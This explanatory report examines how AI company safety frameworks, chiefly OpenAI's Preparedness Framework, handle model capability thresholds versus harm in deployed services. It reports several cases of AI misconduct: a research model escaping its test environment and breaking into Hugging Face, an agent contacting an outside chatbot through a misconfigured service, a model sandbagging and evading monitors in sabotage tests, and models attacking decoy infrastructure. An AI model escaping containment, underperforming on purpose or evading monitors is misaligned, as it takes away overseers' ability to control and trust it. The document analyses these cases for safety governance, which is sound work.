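# Scope of AI company safety frameworks: control of models and risk in deployed services

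## Models, systems and services, and what a safety framework is

An AI safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and deciding whether to develop or release them. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced models have dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Most frameworks concern catastrophic harm that a model could cause or help someone cause, such as by making a biological weapon. But people use models through products such as chatbots, companion apps and image generators, and much of the harm that plaintiffs allege and regulators are investigating arises in those products.

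The open question is whether companies should extend their safety frameworks from models to the services in which people use them, or rely on their other policies and the law to address harm in those services.

### The layers of a chatbot reply

Suppose someone who cannot sleep asks a chatbot how many of a certain tablet they can safely take. The reply depends on a stack of components controlled by different teams, sometimes in different companies.

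The weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, are the lowest layer of the system. Given a question, the network uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. The weights usually stay fixed after release and are the same for every user, so they contain no information about who is asking.

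The company running the chatbot places its own text ahead of the question. This hidden text, called the system prompt, may assign the model a role, such as a pharmacy assistant or an affectionate companion, set a tone and rule out topics. The company can rewrite it without further training. Software can also store notes from earlier conversations as memory and add them to the input, so a remark last week about feeling hopeless can affect the answer to a question about tablets. If the chatbot has tools, the model can produce a request, for example to search a drug database. Ordinary software runs the search and gives the result to the model as more text.

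Filters can check both what goes into a model and what comes out. A plan from October 2024 on Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes one such arrangement. Classifiers, which are smaller machine-learning models, score the user's message and then the reply, updating the score with each token so that the software can intervene before the reply is finished. Slower monitoring follows. In one version of the plan, a model that is cheap to run scans the traffic and anything suspicious goes to a stronger model, with human reviewers for cases that need judgment. Anthropic designed this system mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a question about sleeping tablets should not trigger it. A company that wants to detect signs of suicidal intent needs filters designed for that purpose.

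The remaining layers have little to do with machine learning. The interface determines whether the reply arrives as text or in a synthetic voice, and whether a helpline number appears beside it. The account may include a date of birth, which an age check may or may not have confirmed. This matters because dosage advice that is sound for an adult could be dangerous for a thirteen-year-old. People may also review the conversation after it ends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists human review and investigations among the company's monitoring tools after launch, along with classifiers and automated detection, and says the company may learn of incidents from support tickets, regulators or the press.

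### Model, system and service

The terms "AI model" and "AI system" have no settled meaning. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. Many of the official definitions are based on texts from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and each revision of those texts blurred the boundary between models and systems a little more.

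Their own proposal is narrow and fairly easy to apply. A **model** is the trained parameters together with the architecture, meaning the exact specification of how those parameters turn an input into an output. The test for whether an element belongs to the model is whether it is a component and consists of trained parameters. The system prompt is therefore not part of the model, and neither is a database from which the chatbot retrieves documents. A small set of added weights that adapts a model to a new task is part of it. Filters are harder to classify because some are lists of rules and others are trained networks.

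A **system** is a model together with its instructions, tools, memory, filters and monitoring. Sun and colleagues also include an interface for inputs and outputs. They follow Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, under which models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, "such as for example a user interface". The European Commission likewise normally counts AI agents, which are models equipped to carry out tasks, as systems because they normally have an interface.

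A **service** is a system offered to users, together with the app or website, accounts, age checks, default settings, moderation and support that come with it. Sun and colleagues do not treat the service as a third category, and they have little need to, because their purpose is to sort out duties under laws that distinguish models from systems. But a company can buy access to a complete system, filters included, and then decide for itself who may sign up and what a new user sees first, and those decisions are hard to discuss without a separate word.

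Many services can use the same model. Under recital 97, a developer may supply a model as a direct download or through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive replies, and other firms may then build the model into their own products. Suppose one company trains a model and runs a general chatbot on it, a second uses the same model for a school homework tutor, and a third uses it for a romantic companion app. The weights are identical in all three, but each service would handle the question about tablets with its own system prompt, stored memories and age policy. The first company may see the text that passes through its API without knowing that the person typing is thirteen, while the companion app's operator may have the user's birth date but know little about how the model behaves under stress. If the operator downloaded the weights and runs them on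 its own machines, the developer may not see the conversations at all.

Sun and colleagues describe a case in which a court distinguished between a model and the system built on it. The court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese application, of producing obscene material. It blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that system-level components had elicited the model's behaviour.

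**Service-level harm** is harm that depends on how a service is designed, run or used, and not only on what its model can do. An episode from July 2025 shows how much a chatbot's behaviour can change while its model's weights stay the same. Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began posting replies with Nazi references, some of them unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the problem to a code update on the night of July 7. The company called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*, and said the update was active for 16 hours. Its engineers removed instructions one at a time to find those responsible for the behaviour. According to the xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), they identified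 three passages, one of which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

This is xAI's account of its own failure, in a week when it was also launching a new model. The instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of a thread do not mention Nazis, so that content had to come from the model's weights or from the posts that Grok was answering. The episode therefore shows only that a change outside the model was enough to set off the harm. A second fault that month appears to have come from the model itself. Grok 4, the new model, tended to look up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering on sensitive subjects, although it had no official instruction to do so. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the system prompt and said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

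### Where safety frameworks came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on the idea, which it named responsible scaling policies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy on September 19, 2023, and METR set out the general proposal a week later.

In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling up until the protections improve. METR wanted five things in it:

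- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
- the protections needed to contain catastrophic risk;
- procedures for evaluation that catch warning signs early;
- a response, which may be a pause, if a model passes the limits before the protections are ready;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the company keeps its word.

METR's main illustration was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to ensure that users could not get this help, and that nobody could steal the weights and so escape the restrictions. If it could not keep users from getting the help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. In a footnote, METR also counted better plugins, tools and prompting as forms of "scaling", so the idea covered more than the weights. But METR had added capability in mind,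 and a new age setting or a more affectionate persona would not obviously count.

Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the approach, and limited its own policy to catastrophic risks, "where an AI model directly causes large scale devastation". It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, with stricter requirements at each higher level. It told customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude. Although the hazards it addressed were those of the model, Anthropic compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market.

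Governments took up the idea within weeks. Before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) put "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for leading developers, and suggested a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plugins. Its glossary defined an AI system as adaptable and autonomous "products and services", a much broader definition than the one Sun and colleagues later proposed.

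The practice spread with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model or system.

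The Seoul text covers both models and systems. In the full text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), nearly every undertaking refers to "models and systems" or "model or system". The text does not define the two terms separately and never uses the word "service". Signatories agreed that risk assessments should consider the context of deployment, foreseeable use and misuse, and how well their mitigations work, and that they might define thresholds partly by deployment context. A company could therefore meet the commitments with a framework that looks closely at its own chatbot, or with one that is almost entirely about model capabilities but takes some account of context. The UK government's press release of the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, is closer to the second reading, describing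 the frameworks as documents on how companies will measure the risks of "their frontier AI models".

METR's list of twelve from December 2025 includes ten of the sixteen original signatories. By then the documents had also begun to take on legal weight, since California and the European Union now require large developers to have similar ones. OpenAI therefore has two documents. It published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets those laws, and it calls its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and still describes it as voluntary.

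### The other documents a company keeps

A framework is one document among several, and the companies say so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July, describes itself as "only one part of our overall approach to safety" and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns harms below the framework's severity threshold to a wider "safety stack". Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves less capable models to the company's broader governance program.

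A usage policy sets rules for customers and users. It might forbid an app developer from offering medical advice without a warning, and a developer that breaks the rules can lose access. A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should act, including how it should respond to a worrying question about tablets. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution and uses it to shape its models.

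In a system card, a company reports the safety tests it ran for a particular release and what it found. The name has changed as the products have. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the older label for Gemini 3 Pro, although that card also describes product-level safety filtering. A safety framework, by contrast, sets out in advance which results should delay or stop a release.

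Product launch reviews are the closest to the service and the hardest to see from outside. Before a company releases a feature such as a voice mode or memory that carries over between conversations, staff may check it for privacy, legal exposure and risks to children. Like a safety framework, such a review can stop a launch. But it is usually internal, and without a published standard outsiders cannot tell what level of risk the reviewers accepted.

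## Capability thresholds and deployment caps, step by step

The main rule in most frameworks is that the company must hold back a model with certain dangerous abilities until it considers its protections good enough. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a useful example because the company has now taken a model through all of it. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at the framework's highest level of danger for cyberattacks.

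### From threat model to decision

The April 2025 version of the framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of more capable AI. For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes who or what could cause severe harm through the model's abilities, and how. One threat model describes a person with basic technical training who uses a model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI includes an area only if staff can identify a plausible route to severe harm and build a test for the ability involved. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, approves the threat models.

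Staff then derive capability thresholds from each threat model. A capability is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole production process through connected equipment without human help |
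| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

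The next step is to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will fail a test it could have passed, so testers try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. They use a variant that almost never refuses, the most powerful settings, and the best available software for letting the model plan and use tools. If the company intends to release the weights, testers should also try training the model further, as an attacker could. METR lists full elicitation among the elements that companies' policies share.

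OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can lower a model's measured capability. Astra scored 48.44% on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, or 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. OpenAI's marker for concern was 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

OpenAI calls such markers indicative thresholds and sets them before testing. A score above the marker suggests that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then accept that conclusion or ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. Choosing the markers takes considerable judgement. OpenAI used four biology tests to look for Critical ability in Astra. For three of them, it set the marker after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that this was difficult. Astra scored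 below the marker on all four tests. On one, predicting how mutations alter the function of a human protein, its best score was 0.40 against a marker of 0.60.

Because people keep finding better ways to use a model, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's abilities. A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. In that case, the company must find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound. This is a practical concern with Astra because, when OpenAI told it to underperform in tests, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

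If a model has reached a threshold, staff list the ways in which the associated harm could come about in the planned release. They match each one with safeguards, a method of measuring how well those work, and a level they must reach. Against malicious users the company can rely on three kinds of claim:

- users cannot get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals);
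- monitoring will catch misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale;
- the people with access are trustworthy.

OpenAI gives a separate list of arguments for cases where a model could cause harm without a malicious user. The company might argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that the surrounding system would stop it.

All this goes into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and may recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. The group also considers what other companies have already released. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also publicly announce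 the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

The weak point is the word "sufficiently". Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, thought the 2025 version was better structured than its predecessor. But Stein-Perlman (2025) objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, if limited, because the company must set a target for each safeguard, but the framework gives no figure for how much residual risk is too much.

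### How the deployment cap changed

The first version had something closer to a fixed limit. In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas, which then included persuasion. It gave each model one grade before mitigations, its term for safeguards, and another with them in place. The second grade determined what the company could do:

| Highest grade after mitigations | Release | Further development |
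|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Barred | Allowed |
| Critical | Barred | Barred |

The first row is the deployment cap. A model graded high for cybersecurity before mitigations could still be released if the mitigations brought the grade down to medium. If they did not, OpenAI could keep developing the model but not release it. A grade above medium after mitigations in any one area was enough to block release, even if the model looked safe in the others.

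Testers got the second grade by running the same evaluations again on the protected model. In 2025 OpenAI dropped this method as "flawed", without explaining the flaw at length. One fairly obvious flaw is that a model that refuses every question on a weapons test will score close to zero, even though an attacker with a good jailbreak may still recover the whole ability. OpenAI now rates the ability once, at full strength, and assesses each safeguard separately.

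The 2025 version also dropped the low and medium levels. OpenAI may release a model at High once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model at Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The newer cap is looser in one respect, because it depends on a judgement made inside the company. Under the 2023 rule, an outsider could at least have compared a published grade with a published limit. But OpenAI also made the Critical level for cybersecurity easier to reach. The 2023 definition referred to exploits "across all software projects", a standard that perhaps no model would ever have met. The 2025 definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model could plausibly exploit, and within 17 months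 OpenAI had decided that a model met this standard.

### Astra, the first model at the Critical level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

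OpenAI had already stopped some of its training for another reason. In July, a research model it had not planned to release escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

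OpenAI published the formal finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). The first evidence came from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. That score may overstate Astra's ability, because in one case described in the system card, it failed with the flaw it had been given and succeeded with another it recalled from a different year. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

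Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI, Astra built an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Two targets and a set of browser flaws are not obviously "many" critical systems. But under the framework, OpenAI can weigh the evidence as a whole, and here it chose the stricter option because of the doubt.

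At Critical, OpenAI had to protect against both attackers using Astra and unauthorised actions by Astra itself. Against attackers, it trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one in twelve requests got past the model's own refusals, although the requests were chosen to be hard and classifiers provide a second barrier. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

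To test for the other danger, OpenAI put decoy targets in simulated hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack it in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. A week later OpenAI cautioned in the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can notice that they are being tested. The company also extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

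OpenAI released Astra on September 3, having concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra had more control than its predecessor over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers asked it to attempt sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Still, monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release, and it had become less dependable with Astra.

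OpenAI did not stop all development in August, but its rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it can argue that its pauses and new controls met that condition. The release is harder to reconcile with a 2025 passage in which OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The framework's tables give example safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI described the protections for a Critical model in posts and a system card while Astra was already on its way to release. Outsiders therefore had no earlier standard to check the decision against.

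日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, describes an early test of the company's controls on development. On September 20, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes, so the response was slow if this alert was of that kind. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 and added two further barriers.

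### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On August 18, between the first warning about Astra and its release, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the rewrite to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dates from 2023. In a milder post that day, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations.

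The Hugging Face break-in had exposed a gap in the timing of safeguards. Checks before release cannot prevent harm that a model does during testing, and the framework requires safeguards during development only if someone forecasts that the model will be dangerous enough to need them. Nobody had made that forecast for the model that escaped. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model was not being monitored because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated it.

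The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's responsibilities among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) and said that research leaders for each area report to its head of safety. In both accounts, separate people are in charge of biological and cyber risks, but the accounts differ on whether a single team still exists.

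OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. On September 28, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI wants documentation approaching that standard before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The nine posts on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9 do not include a new Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI posted on November 18, covers safeguards in research, internal use and public release, but it describes current practice.

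OpenAI's announcements so far suggest that the rewrite will mainly extend the framework back to training and internal use. That would address the Hugging Face incident but do little about a companion app that encourages a lonely teenager to spend all night talking to it. OpenAI has also said that the new version will better reflect the environments in which models operate. Those could include consumer services, but the announcements don't commit OpenAI to covering new kinds of harm there.

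### What happens below the threshold

Astra went through every step because it reached a threshold. For a model that reaches none, the procedure ends at evaluation.

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind explicitly deems a model acceptable for deployment if it reaches no threshold. If the three services from the previous section (a general chatbot, a homework tutor and a romantic companion) all ran on one such model, the rule would apply equally to each. The result would not depend on whether the companion app checks ages, remembers what a user said about self-harm, or sends messages at night to bring people back. Those choices may determine whether anyone comes to harm, but they do not change what the model can do in the areas the framework lists.

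OpenAI's procedure is similar. If the automated test results stay below their markers, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical ability and recommend no further action. OpenAI then applies the framework to the model again only if a significant change in how it is deployed, such as a major new feature, makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. Letting the model run all day as an agent with little supervision might qualify, because more independence could help it carry out a cyberattack, but a warmer personality or a lower minimum age almost certainly would not. If a change does qualify, OpenAI assesses the model against the same thresholds as before.

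Google replies that its framework is not its only protection. Its other practices still apply to a model below every threshold, and the Gemini 3 Pro model card, discussed in the previous section, describes product-level safety filtering. "Acceptable for deployment" therefore means acceptable with respect to the risks the framework covers. This is a good answer to the concern that such a model is released unchecked. A framework for risks such as biological weapons is also an odd place to choose default settings for a product such as a homework tutor.

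But even if this reply is right, the framework itself does not control these harms, so protection against them depends on how firm the company's other practices are. OpenAI tested Astra's responses to users under 18 in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and reported the results in the model's system card, outside the part that deals with the Preparedness Framework. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. If it had done worse, no threshold in the framework would have delayed the release. OpenAI does refer to a "safety bar" for the model's behaviour, and a bad enough result might have stopped the launch under another policy, but the framework gives no score at which that would happen.

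### Where the procedure already reaches into services

Once a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI's safeguards extend beyond its weights. The examples in the 2025 framework include identity checks, limits on how much a customer can use the model, bans, and measures to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Suggested tests include having a team pose as attackers to see how many accounts it can create undetected, and timing how long OpenAI takes to block a newly discovered jailbreak. These tests measure how well OpenAI runs a service, so they would make little sense for a model that isn't deployed.

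Astra's safeguards work in the same way. For accounts that it considers higher risk, OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests and monitors for abuse across conversations as well as within one. If a monitor flags a possible unauthorised action by Astra in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no apparent link to cybersecurity.

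After release, AI agents and human staff continue to monitor for users involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and for cases in which the model itself has misbehaved, 日本時事新聞 reports. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks one message at a time cannot do. OpenAI also restricts some of its models' strongest abilities to people it has vetted, through the Daybreak programme for cyber defence and the Rosalind programme for the life sciences.

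So the frameworks do cover services, but the service controls are there to block listed threats. Staff start with a listed threat, work out how it could come about in a particular release, choose safeguards that would block those routes, and measure each safeguard against the same threat. An identity check gets credit in a Safeguards Report if it keeps a banned hacker out. The same check might also reveal that a user is thirteen, but that would not strengthen the case for release, and failing to detect the user's age would not weaken it.

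OpenAI has comparable tools for other harms. One, called safety context, combines warning signs from several conversations so that the system can respond to a risk that no single message reveals. The system card includes tests of Astra with this safeguard on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. The safeguard is technically similar to the monitoring that OpenAI uses against hackers, but under the Preparedness Framework a model's release does not depend on how well the safeguard works for someone at risk of suicide.

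## Which harms count as severe enough

Before testing begins, a company has to decide how severe a harm must be for its safety framework to cover it. That decision largely explains why a conversation about suicide can go badly wrong without affecting anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies set very different severity thresholds, and OpenAI now uses two.

### The severity tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill "many individuals". The 2025 version put the number of people in the thousands. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* used much lower figures. Anthropic and Google give no figure. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "severe" harm.

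| Framework | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems |
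| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | "Severe" harm, with no figure |

OpenAI's 2025 threshold is at least forty times higher than its 2026 threshold for deaths, and two hundred times higher for economic damage. The lower figures follow California's law on frontier AI, and OpenAI allows for a different definition in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps legal definitions out of its main policy and puts them in separate compliance documents. But in its proposed rules for governments, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's.

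OpenAI lowered its bar for severe harm from thousands of deaths in 2025 to 51 in 2026, but this did not move the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both documents cover. In 2026 OpenAI described its top two tiers for these threats in almost the same words as the High and Critical thresholds of 2025. The severity test mostly affects which kinds of harm get a threshold at all.

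All these tests concern harm that could happen. OpenAI notes that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never occurred, which is reasonable because waiting for the first engineered pandemic would be too dangerous. But a company can therefore count harm from a weapon that nobody has built as severe while leaving out a kind of harm that plaintiffs already allege in court.

### OpenAI's five criteria

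Severity is one of five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks the capability behind it. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework in choosing them, and they are unusually explicit. Google DeepMind attributed its own choice of risks to "early research", and Future of Life Institute (2025) found no description of a formal method behind it. OpenAI requires a risk to be:

- plausible, meaning that staff can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm;
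- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning that a plausible threat model leads to harm above the bar;
- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible measure could stop it from following.

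Emotional dependence is a useful test of these criteria because it develops through ordinary use of a service. It means relying on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that the rest of a person's life suffers. It is easy to describe how this could harm a single user, such as an isolated man who spends every evening with a companion app, stops answering his friends, and in a crisis asks the app for advice when he needs a doctor.

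Something similar would have to happen to thousands of people to count as severe harm in OpenAI's sense. On a very large service, a tiny effect would be enough. For example, if an app's design contributed to one extra death per 100,000 users, a hypothetical rate, it would contribute to 5,000 deaths among 500 million users. The 2025 definition does not require the deaths to come from one event, so emotional dependence could be both plausible and severe if OpenAI adds up separate deaths.

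It is less clear whether this harm is measurable. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. It also reported that a ChatGPT update developed with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. So OpenAI can test how a model behaves towards a vulnerable user. But the criterion calls for tests of capability, and a chatbot doesn't need exceptional ability to make someone dependent on it. A fairly weak model with an affectionate persona and a good memory might do so more effectively than Astra.

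Under OpenAI's wording, an outcome can also count as new because of its scale or cost. A company could argue that dependence is not a new harm, since people became dependent on online games, forums and simpler chatbots well before 2021. But in 2021 nobody could offer hundreds of millions of people an attentive conversation partner at any hour for almost nothing. OpenAI reasoned similarly about persuasion in 2023, when it warned that models could make persuasive content almost free to produce.

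The main obstacle to counting emotional dependence as severe is the requirement that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Dependence grows over weeks or months, and a company can respond by changing the model, limiting late-night sessions or directing people to help. A user's death is irremediable, but one death is far below OpenAI's bar. A company that noticed a pattern could act before the deaths reached the thousands, so on this reading emotional dependence does not meet the requirement.

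The reading assumes that somebody notices the harm. OpenAI can exclude a harm because people could correct it in time, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't then require the company to look for it. OpenAI may change the criteria in its current rewrite, since it wrote in August 2026 that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### One event or a thousand conversations

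OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires that the deaths arise from a single incident, a condition the 2025 definition lacks. If someone used a model to plan a chemical attack that killed 51 people in a railway station, those deaths would meet the condition. It would not be met if 1,000 people who had never met took their own lives over two years after a chatbot encouraged them, even if the conversation made a material difference in every case.

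Only the attack meets the condition. Each conversation fails to meet it because it led to one death, even though the conversations together led to almost twenty times as many deaths as the attack.

OpenAI writes that its definition "includes" harm from a single incident of this size, so severe harm that takes another form could in principle count. It would still have to fall into one of the document's four categories, which are cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Encouraging suicide doesn't fit easily into any of them.

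OpenAI also leaves the word "incident" undefined in its severity test. If all 1,000 deaths followed from one faulty update, a lawyer could argue that the update was the incident. xAI similarly treated 16 hours of offensive posts by Grok as one failure with one cause. The argument would be much weaker if the deaths resulted from default settings that had not changed since launch.

A thousand deaths would fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework, unless enough other users suffered grave injuries. On a plain reading, neither the attack nor the suicides would destabilise global systems, so both seem to fall below Anthropic's threshold too. Its policy does, however, cover models that could help with chemical weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

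There are good reasons to care whether deaths happen all at once. A single attack can overwhelm hospitals and leave no time to learn from the first victims. Requiring a single event also makes a legal duty easier to apply, because a regulator can count the victims without a statistical argument about thousands of individuals. These reasons justify treating the attack as more urgent than 51 scattered deaths, but hardly as more urgent than 1,000.

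### The argument over diffuse harm

The 1,000 suicides are an example of **diffuse harm**, harm spread over many users or events, with no single case large enough to count as a catastrophe. Companies have some sound reasons to leave it out of their frameworks.

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on its main measures against the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a pathogen, and a committee that also had to review the tone of an AI homework tutor might do both jobs badly.

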